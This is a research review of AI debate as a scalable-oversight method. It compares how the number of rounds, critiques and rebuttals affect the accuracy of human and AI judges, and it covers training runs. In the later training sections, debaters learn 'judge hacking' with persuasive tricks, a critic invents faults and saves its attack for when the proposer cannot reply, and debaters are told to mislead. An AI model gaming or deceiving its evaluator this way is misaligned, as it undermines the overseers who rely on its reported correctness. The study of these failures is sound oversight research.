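Two more studies used three rounds without a hidden passage. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether statements about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the pandemic and half were sceptics. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judge could question them in each round.

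Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy changed little, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about seven points from debate. The formats differed most in how often judges moved from a correct first opinion to a wrong final one, which happened among mainstream judges in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Each format had 448 sessions, and a session took about 11 minutes.

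Carro and colleagues' October 2026 study of unfamiliar technologies used copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters and limited each speech to 100 words to hold the judge's attention. The 507 participants were split among five conditions, and each judged one debate or consultancy. The researchers aimed for about half the people in each condition to start with a false general belief about the topic.

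Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate (p = 0.028). It did not improve after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for the debates (38 correct before, 53 after) and 80 for the consultancies.

With groups of this size, the 16-point gain is weaker evidence than it sounds. The debate group happened to start ten points behind the consultancy group and finished less than nine points ahead. In a simple comparison of final scores, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four. In another condition, Carro and colleagues asked judges about a related claim after the debate, and 58.4% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. The judges who went on to discuss the debate in groups had improved from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, but this gain was not significant after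 correction for multiple tests (p = 0.118). It is some reassurance that human judges' accuracy rose in all the debate conditions. AI judges showed no such consistent gain.

Neither study collected verdicts after the first or second round, so all the improvement could have come from the opening speeches, or the judges might have needed the rebuttals to change their minds.

### Why the gains can't be credited to extra rounds

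Put side by side, the studies seem to tell a simple story in which one or two rounds fail and three succeed.

| Study | Average or fixed rounds | Debaters | What the judge could read of the source | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 1 | Freelance writers | Whole story, 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74%, quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 2 | Freelance writers | Whole story, up to 5 minutes a verdict | 72.2% | 74.8%, quotations only |
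| Michael and colleagues | 2.7 | University debaters and researchers | Quotations | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | 3.8 | GPT-4 | Quotations | 78% | 80%, consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 3 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Quotations | 88% | 78%, consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | 3 | GPT-4o | Citations in the speeches | 70.1% | 60.0%, consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 57.6% | 48.8%, consultancy |

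The GPT-4 debates run by Michael and colleagues do not fit the idea that more rounds make judges more accurate. They averaged 3.8 rounds, the most in the table, and did no better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues also used GPT-4-type models and the same collection of stories, and their three-round debates had a ten-point advantage over consultancy.

Debater skill probably explains much of that difference. In the GPT-4 debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated quotations the debaters had already used, compared with 3% in debates between people. A judge learns little from an extra round if the debaters fill it with old evidence. When Khan and colleagues used weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, human judges were less accurate in debate than they were with GPT-4-Turbo, although the questions were different.

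Access to the story also matters. Parrish and colleagues' judges could get 63% to 70% of the questions right in 90 seconds with no help, so a debate could add little. It could add far more in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where judges knew the story only through the debaters.

The studies also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with quotations alone, which is a demanding baseline because a writer on each side had picked out the best evidence. The later studies compared it with consultancy, which is easier to beat. With that baseline, Parrish and colleagues might have reported a success with one round. Khan and colleagues tested quotations without arguments on an AI judge and found that it was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, the same pattern Parrish and colleagues saw in people. None of the later studies gave human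 judges the quotations alone, so the arguments, in any number of rounds, may help the judge less than the evidence that comes with them.

The studies also differed in other settings, including speech and transcript length. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate so they could learn from their mistakes, while Carro and colleagues' judges saw only one debate each. Quotation tools varied less than one might expect. Parrish and colleagues' judges could click on a quotation to find it in the story, and in both hidden-passage studies the software marked genuine quotations. The only studies that lacked such a check were ones without a hidden passage.

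Michael and colleagues offered an explanation in which rounds matter, but the number of rounds doesn't capture their effect. The debaters in their experiment never knew which round would be the last, so a debater who lied always risked an answer from the opponent, whereas Parrish and colleagues' first-round writers faced no reply at all. If this explanation is right, the possibility of another round could keep the opening speeches honest even in debates that end after one. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary what the debaters are told about the length separately from the length itself.

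### Has anyone randomised the number of rounds?

None of these researchers assigned human judges at random to debates with different numbers of rounds, and a search of papers from 2025 onward found nobody else who has. The closest experiment varied the number of layers of criticism. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave exam questions to 32 university graduates, most of whom worked full-time labelling data for AI systems. At the lowest level, a person answered the question. At the next, a person read two such answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At each further level, a person also read two critiques from the level below. The researchers assigned people to levels at random, with 64 questions in each subject.

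| Exam | Who wrote the material | Answer alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | People | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| School mathematics | People | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Harder mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English reading, another exam | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

With material written by people, accuracy rose at every level, but much of the gain came from the extra work behind each verdict. A third-level verdict rests on about seven people's work, and Wen and colleagues compared it with majority votes at lower levels that took the same total effort. The best of those votes reached 63.3% on English reading, 3.9 points below the third level, and 91.2% on mathematics, 2.6 points below. With 64 questions, each gap is about two questions.

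In the last two rows, Alibaba's AI model Qwen2.5 wrote the answers and critiques that people read. The first critique produced most of the improvement in accuracy, and the third level lowered accuracy by two or three questions, which could easily be chance.

Nobody in the critique chains was assigned to defend a wrong answer, so a later critic could agree with an earlier one. In a debate, one side will use every additional round to make the wrong answer look better, and the honest side has to use its own rounds to counter those arguments.

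## Do more rounds make AI judges more accurate?

More rounds usually don't make AI judges more accurate. AI judges are cheap enough for researchers to test them on the same questions with shorter and longer debates, which nobody has done with human judges. In most of these tests, nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from the opening speeches. The exception was a panel of AI models that rated how harmful chatbot responses were, which kept improving up to three rounds. The debaters in all these experiments were existing models that had not been trained to win debates.

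### One to six rounds of debate

Khan and colleagues ran hidden-passage debates of one to six rounds on 400 questions, using the same best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo debaters as in their human trial. The AI judge's accuracy in the standard three-round debates left plenty of room for extra rounds to help. It picked the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and the two answers, and about 92% when it could read the whole story.

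The AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after the second round. A six-round debate with 150-word speeches is 1,800 words long, so the weaker judge may have struggled with the length as much as with the arguments.

Khan and colleagues took the results to mean that the wrong side becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on. That follows for GPT-3.5-Turbo but not for GPT-4-Turbo, whose accuracy stayed steady, so neither side gained an advantage over the other.

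They read the transcripts behind every wrong verdict in their human trial and thought the main problem was the honest debater's choice of quotations. It had chosen poor ones in 67% of these debates, often missing a line that settled the question or repeating quotations from an earlier round. In 26%, it hadn't properly answered its opponent. If the honest side never finds its best evidence, extra rounds mainly give the other side more room to argue.

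Another of their measurements seems to contradict this. To choose among the 16 versions of a speech, GPT-4-Turbo estimated how likely each one was to convince a judge. From round to round, these estimates fell for the wrong side and rose for the right side, so the wrong answer was getting harder to defend.

The two results can both be true. The estimates came from GPT-4-Turbo, while the clear loss of accuracy was in GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the two models may be persuaded by different speeches. Kenton and colleagues, who borrowed much of the design, note that the method compared each speech with a dummy argument, whereas a judge weighs it against what the opponent said. An average can also change without affecting accuracy, for example if a weak speech becomes weaker in a debate its side was already losing.

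Consultancy did improve with more rounds. Khan and colleagues suggest that the judge deferred less to the consultant as it asked more questions. Consultants became less persuasive over time whichever answer they were defending. Accuracy in consultancy is the average of how often the judge believes an honest consultant and how often it disbelieves a dishonest one, so it rises if dishonest consultants lose more credibility than honest ones. If the judge believes honest consultants 95% of the time and dishonest ones 80% of the time, accuracy is (95 + 20) / 2 = 57.5%. If further questions reduce those rates to 90% and 60%, accuracy rises to 65%. Debate's lead over consultancy will therefore tend to be bigger in an experiment with one round than in one with six.

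Extra computing did help when Khan and colleagues used it for the judge instead. Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo on the same debate raised accuracy by four points, and using more than three verdicts brought no further gain.

### Three rounds or one, on nine tasks

Debates about a hidden passage might be a special case, because a debater can quote the decisive line straight away. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared three rounds with one on nine sets of 128 questions. Three sets were about articles that only the debaters could read. Five had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic, school mathematics and graduate-level science. The last set combined text and images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, told to keep each speech within 150 words. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, but only Gemini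 Pro 1.5 judged the image questions because the others could not read them.

The number of rounds had no significant effect on accuracy in debate or consultancy. On a single set of 128 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about eight points. Pooling the five sets with no hidden information reduces the margin to under four points. Extra rounds could still have added an undetected point or two, but a large gain is unlikely.

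Speaking in turn instead of simultaneously made no significant difference either. If rebuttals mattered much to these judges, the second speaker's extra rebuttal should have affected the results.

When the judges had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which were moderately weaker than the debaters, did slightly better or no better with a debate than alone. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone. Extra rounds are unlikely to help more than a whole debate did.

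Kenton and colleagues called the result a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. They also suspected that judges could answer the hidden-passage questions after the first round. If so, those questions are a weak test of the value of pointing out an opponent's mistakes.

Their reading of failed debates also suggests that the judge was part of the problem. They studied 24 debates with nothing hidden in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge hadn't used it. The 12 debates about common misconceptions failed for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer.

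### One critique, with and without rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues tested the first critique separately from the replies that follow it. They used 976 competitive-programming problems, with solutions graded right or wrong by hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution. In *opening-only debate*, it also read the critic's opening verdict and reasons, but not the two later rounds of argument in a full debate.

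A few weeks later, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight combinations of task and models. The debaters are stronger than the judge in each one. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Questions | Solution only | With critic's opening | With rebuttals too |
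|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 120 | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 119 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 976 | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 975 | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 988 | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
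| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The critic's opening raised macro-F1 by about seven points on average. Rebuttals lowered it by half a point, raising four scores and lowering four. In the three combinations where debate beat consultancy on code and logic (the first three rows of the table), the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of questions. With the Gemini models, rebuttals changed one verdict out of 120.

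Elasky and colleagues estimate that rebuttals also raised the cost of judging one logic puzzle from $0.13 to $0.49 with the Gemini models and from $0.76 to $1.55 with Claude, excluding the cost of the solution itself.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when two conditions held. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two code combinations where debate failed, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than a judge reading the solution alone, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

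The second is that the judge must check what the critic says. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code. No person checked these labels, so large differences are more reliable than exact figures. Judges in the three successful combinations did their own work in 78% to 100% of the sampled verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% of verdicts when it saw only the solution, but in 16% once it had read the critic's opening. For the smaller Qwen judge, the figure fell from 61% to 25%.

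One programming problem shows how a critique can help a judge find a bug. The program had to build a tree from n points so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given total, or say that no such tree existed. It rejected totals below n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so three points can't give less than five. The Qwen judge confirmed this, tried the program on three points with a total of three, and found that it reported success but built a tree with a total of five. Without the critic, the same judge had retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program.

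More rounds don't help a judge that doesn't check the debaters' claims. In another problem, the correct output for the input 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic raised this input in its extra final speech, although it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for 0 and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

Rebuttals made the weak judges check claims themselves more often. The rate rose from 16% to 31% for gpt-oss and from 25% to 53% for the smaller Qwen. Accuracy on code barely moved because the checks were often wrong. The post describes these judges making elementary arithmetic mistakes when they try to verify a claim.

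The smaller Qwen judge was also the easiest to sway. On code, rebuttals gave the proposer a second turn and changed 132 of this judge's 988 verdicts, 104 from reject to accept and 28 from accept to reject. Its error rate stayed at about 22% because it accepted more of the correct solutions and more of the wrong ones.

Capable judges can make mistakes by checking too eagerly. The original instructions told the judge to build its own test of the program. In some full debates, the larger Qwen judge reported a bug that didn't exist and overruled a proposer and critic who had both correctly said the solution worked. When the researchers simplified the instructions, full and opening-only debates both scored 0.847.

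### How far the critic results carry over

The judges in the successful combinations may benefit more from the critic's verdict than from its reasoning. In the paper, their macro-F1 is within three points of the critic's. In a later post, Elasky and colleagues go further, arguing that much of debate's benefit probably comes from judges rubber-stamping a better critic. On code, the larger Qwen judge had a recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap reflects question difficulty, since a good critic mostly fails on hard questions. But if the judge largely adopts the critic's stance, rebuttals can do little to improve accuracy, because the format doesn't let the critic change its stance after the opening.

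In the paper by Elasky and colleagues, the critic also agreed with the proposer in 68% to 82% of debates, depending on the models. Those debates had no disagreement to address in the two rounds of "rebuttals", which helps explain why so few verdicts changed. If all 36 verdicts that rebuttals changed for the larger Qwen judge came from the 220 or so debates in which the critic disagreed, rebuttals would have changed about one in six of the disputed verdicts, far more than the overall figure suggests. Even so, of the 36 changes, 22 were towards accepting the solution and 14 towards rejecting it, and the judge made slightly more errors overall.

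A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected in the comments on the post that this format isn't adversarial debate and is closer to a grader with extra help. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats under training. The objection matters a good deal for the question of rounds. Their results show that an honest second opinion needs stating only once, but they provide much less evidence about debates in which one side must defend a wrong answer to the end.

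### A safety panel that improved up to three rounds

The clearest gains from extra rounds come from a different kind of judging, in which a panel of AI models decides whether a chatbot has given harmful help. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*. Their test set has 11,100 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety rules, and people scored each response for harm from 1 to 10. On the panel, a critic argues that the response is unsafe, a defender disputes this, and a judge gives a score. Qwen3-14B played all three roles.

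The researchers measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the panel and the people agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 88% of responses and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

| Maximum rounds | κ | Cost per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
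| 0 (judge alone) | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

The first round accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. The second and third add roughly 0.02 each, and the fourth and fifth together lower the score by about 0.01. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to noise and accumulating errors, but it is small, and they give no margins of error for this comparison. Their finished system uses three rounds, so its other settings may work best at that length. GPT-4o, judging alone without debate, reached 0.759.

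Later rounds could be more useful in this format because the question is one of degree, so the critic and the defender can move closer to agreement, unlike debaters who are each assigned an answer. They could also have more to argue about, because the system picks five aspects of safety for each response and both sides address all of them. Picking aspects isn't essential, though, since the panel still scored 0.724 in three rounds without it.

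A debate can also end early, if both sides settle on the same level of risk or a new speech closely repeats an old one. The rows for four and five rounds therefore give the maximum number of rounds, not the number each debate used. Many debates probably ended sooner, since raising the maximum from three rounds to five increased the cost by only 13%. Nobody knows how the panel would have done if every debate had run for five full rounds.

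### AI judges who lose accuracy by reading a debate

All these comparisons assume that some debate is better than none, which isn't a safe assumption for AI judges. Carro and colleagues asked AI judges for an answer before and after reading the same kind of debates that had made their human judges more accurate.

| Judge | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
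| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Of the AI judges, only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate after debate. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from well above chance to slightly below it. The human judges started with far lower accuracy, so they had much more to learn from a debate. Most of the AI judges already knew the answer, and each speech for the wrong side was another chance to persuade them otherwise. Carro and colleagues didn't vary the number of rounds, so their results can't show whether one round would have lowered accuracy less.

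In another test, judges received instructions to hold a general view of the topic, which was true half the time and false the other half. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 stick more closely to whichever view it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true view and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more open to correction, and its accuracy with a false view rose from 4% to 20%.

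In a further test, seven AI judges read each debate and then discussed it for three rounds. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a change that could easily be chance. When the panel mixed models from different companies, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% (p = 0.006). The other experiments in this section usually lack this variety, because both debaters are copies of one model.

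### Why later rounds add so little

One explanation is that the debaters run out of things to say. Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters often repeated their quotations, as did the debaters in Khan and colleagues' study. The one system that gained from a third round, the safety panel, also cuts off speeches that repeat earlier ones, which fits this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that debaters use their best evidence first. A debater can put its strongest quotation in the opening speech, and picking the most persuasive of 16 drafts encourages this. Later speeches may then offer new but weaker evidence. This would explain why a critic's opening added seven points of macro-F1 and the rebuttals added none.

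Both accounts predict that accuracy will level off, but neither explains why it sometimes falls, or why the smaller Qwen judge changed 132 verdicts without becoming more accurate. Explaining these results also requires looking at how the judge reads the debate. A weak judge treats each speech as testimony, so more speeches change its verdicts without making them more accurate. Telling the judge to think harder doesn't reliably help. When Kenton and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step before answering, accuracy stayed the same or fell, and they suspected that weaker judges were trusting their own reasoning over the debaters' better arguments.

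Elasky and colleagues gave the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model the code debates that the 35-billion one had already judged. The stronger judge was far better at assessing a solution without the debate, scoring 0.801 against 0.661. It scored 0.847 with the critic's opening, almost the same as the weaker judge, and 0.837 with rebuttals. If poor reading had been holding the weaker judge back, the stronger one should have gained more from the rebuttals. So for a judge that is already competent, the limit seems to be what the debaters know and choose to say.

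That limit might change with training. Kenton and colleagues expected that debaters trained against a judge could learn to use later rounds to rebut their opponent's latest arguments, which untrained models seldom do well.

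## Do more rounds help once debaters are trained to win?

More rounds sometimes help once debaters are trained to win. In Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs, adding a rebuttal clearly helped when the judge was weak but made no difference when the judge was fairly capable. In another group's run, the critic also gave a closing speech after the rebuttal and learned to exploit having the last word.

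A rebuttal that changes few verdicts in a test can still matter in training. Elasky and colleagues found that judges gave nearly the same verdicts with and without rebuttals, but they warn that this doesn't show rebuttals are useless for training. A test measures the judge only on the solutions a model writes now, and training changes those solutions because the model learns to write more of whatever the judge rewards.

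Suppose 1% of a model's solutions are wrong but worded so that the judge always accepts them, and the judge accepts half of the rest. In a test, a critic that exposed the misleading 1% would raise the judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point. Now suppose each training step scales the share of each kind of solution in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. After ten steps, the misleading solutions make up 91% of the model's output. If a critic cuts the judge's acceptance of them from 100% to 40%, they make up only about 0.1% after the same ten steps.

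A rebuttal affects the critic in a similar way. If nobody can reply, a critic can invent a fault in a correct solution. If the judge believes it, correct solutions earn little more reward than wrong ones, and the model has little incentive to get the answer right. A rebuttal lets the proposer expose the invented fault, but it also gives a proposer with a wrong answer a second chance to persuade the judge. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

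Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the proposer's first speech after training and to discard the critique and any rebuttal. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They would even let the critic lie, as long as the first speech becomes more accurate.

### Training runs before 2026

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic replaced multi-round debates with a single opening speech from each side, because their earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents or stay coherent over several rounds. Each debater wrote about a story hidden from the judge, without seeing the other side's speech. Training rewarded each speech according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer.

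The debaters became more persuasive. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%. The gain came from training the judge, because each accuracy figure pools debates from the same range of weaker and stronger debaters. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy.

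In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues restored the second round, training a small model, Llama 3 8B, on two-round hidden-passage debates in which both sides spoke at once. The model wrote two versions of each speech, and the researchers continued the debate to its end from each one. They then adjusted the model towards the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. An opening speech could therefore lose reward if it left the model open to a good rebuttal.

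The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained to imitate human verdicts from earlier studies. The fully trained debater won 67% of its matches against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the starting model. When equally skilled copies debated, judge accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 points during training.

The second round doesn't seem to have caused this improvement. Arnesen and colleagues trained another model for one-round debates, and the judge was just as accurate on them. In the two-round experiment, accuracy averaged 77% for debate and 75% for double consultancy, in which neither side sees the other's speeches. The debaters may have been poor at rebuttal, or the judge may have ignored it.

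Training against an opponent did help, even when the debaters could not reply to each other. A one-round debate and a one-round double consultancy give the judge the same kind of transcript, so only the training differs. From about halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with speeches from the model trained to debate. In the two-round experiment, the trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model did. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first.

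### Google DeepMind's three formats

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

They compared three formats. In the first, the judge read only the proposer's solution. The second added a critique, and the third added the proposer's rebuttal as well. The proposer and critic split the judge's eight votes as described earlier, and in the third format the solution and the rebuttal earned the same reward. For comparison, they also did a run with an answer key in place of the judge.

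One model played both roles. For each problem, the training program picked one of the speeches at random, had the model write several versions of it and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. Adding a rebuttal to the two-speech format therefore reduces the share of training examples that directly improve the solution from half to about a third.

The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which a perfect judge scores 1. They took a falling coefficient as the sign of *judge hacking*, in which the model wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right.

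Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. It learned persuasive tricks unrelated to the mathematics, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the coefficient held steady for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

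| What set the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability probably matters more, because someone training a model without an answer key can't see when its accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop.

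### Rebuttals and a weaker judge

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that adding a rebuttal gave no further benefit with this judge. They concluded that the critique alone already kept the judge accurate.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. With this weaker judge, each extra speech helped. The judge's coefficient held up best with a rebuttal, next best with a critique alone and worst with only the solution. The model's accuracy on new problems followed the same order.

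With a third speech for rebuttal, the model trained with the weak judge came close to the accuracy of the model trained with the standard judge and two speeches. The weak judge made more mistakes from the start, but its coefficient declined at about the same rate as the standard judge's. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. A poor judge still gives useful feedback if its verdicts favour correct answers on average, but not once the model has learned to fool it.

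Rebuttals didn't help the weakest AI judges in the test-time results, but those judges were small models that often made arithmetic mistakes when they checked a claim. The weakened judge here was a competent model denied room to think, and its debaters had time to adapt. Each rebuttal also gives the judge more text written by a stronger model, so the extra information could account for some of the gain.

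The transcripts were less encouraging than the scores. In two-speech debates with the weak judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs and easily swayed the verdict. Adding rebuttals did not stop this, and the proposer learned to answer with emphatic, accusatory language of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details when there was a rebuttal, and the proposer's opening solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a "tentative positive update" on extra speeches.

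Another of their experiments shows that the first speech can improve even if the critic is misleading. They instructed both debaters to mislead the weak judge, the proposer by giving wrong answers and the critic by arguing for the wrong verdict. The critic invented faults throughout training, and the judge kept believing them. The proposer soon stopped following its instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debates.

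### When the critic has the last word

Another group trained debaters on mathematics at around the same time, and its critic learned to exploit the judge. The group compared two formats. The first was a solution followed by a critique, and the second added a rebuttal by the proposer and a closing speech by the critic, so the critic spoke last in both.

The solutions became more accurate in every run, including one where the judge saw only the solution. With the weaker of two judges, both debate formats did better than that run but worse than an answer key. With the stronger judge, all the runs ended with similar accuracy.

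Meanwhile, the weaker judge's accuracy in four-speech debates dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the four-speech format, it often agreed with the proposer at first and saved its attack for the closing speech, after the proposer had given its rebuttal and could no longer reply.

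The two experiments differ in several ways besides speaking order.

| | Kenton and colleagues | The other group |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, standard or weakened | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave the model room to improve | Harder levels of MATH, a public set of competition problems |
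| Longest format | Solution, critique, rebuttal | Solution, critique, rebuttal, closing critique |
| Last speaker in that format | Proposer | Critic |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, several hundred words |
| Judge's verdicts under a critic | Stayed accurate for much longer than without one | Much worse over training with the weaker judge |
| Accuracy of solutions | Higher peak than without a critic, then level | Rose throughout, with or without a critic |

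Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. They argue that the Qwen model had already mastered most of MATH, which led the other group to weaken it by capping its private reasoning. The critic's longer speeches probably mattered too, since Kenton and colleagues also saw their critic dominate before they imposed word limits. The other group blamed the critic having the last word and no incentive to be honest. It suggested having both sides give their final statements simultaneously, or penalising a critic when the proposer shows that a criticism is unfounded.

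The other group's evidence is thin because its results come from a single random seed and the researchers put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the solution-only run. Solution-only training also didn't collapse in their experiment, so a critic had less to prevent. Still, accuracy rose while the judge deteriorated. Even when the critic usually wins, a better solution can win more often than a worse one, which is enough to push the proposer towards correct answers.

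### Imitating training with best-of-N

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment imitated them with best-of-N, which generates N versions of a speech and keeps the most persuasive one. Khan and colleagues had earlier used best-of-16. Raising N imitates heavier training against the judge.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only yes or no, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. They then scored each solution by working backwards from the rebuttals, assuming that the proposer would choose the best rebuttal to each critique and that the critic would choose the best critique given those rebuttals.

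With a pool of 50 solutions, best-of-N picks the solution ranked r-th from the bottom with probability

(r/50)^N − ((r − 1)/50)^N.

The top-scoring solution therefore has a 2% chance of being selected when N is 1, 18% when N is 10 and 33% when N is 20. The researchers used values of N up to 20 for the proposer and up to 10 for the critic and rebuttals.

They used 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorems to prove in Lean, a proof-checking language. Sonnet had solved each question in at most 60% of its attempts. The table shows how the accuracy of the selected solution changed as the debate got deeper.

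| Task | Solution only, as N rises | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Falls, though the judge's score rises | Rises and no longer falls with N | Rises further |
| Grid puzzles | Rises by about 20 points | Rises | Rises further |
| Lean proofs | Selection partly exploits the judge | Rises | Falls, though the judge accepts more proofs |

On the programming problems, selecting more strongly for solutions that persuaded the judge, with no critique, made the solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critique prevented this, and adding a rebuttal brought accuracy close to its maximum. The general pattern was the same on thirty questions picked with less regard to difficulty, with a bigger gain from rebuttals on the grid puzzles.

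More speeches also use more computation, so for comparison the researchers gave the proposer extra thinking, up to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better than extra thinking on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs. Debate is also less necessary for Lean proofs, because software can check them.

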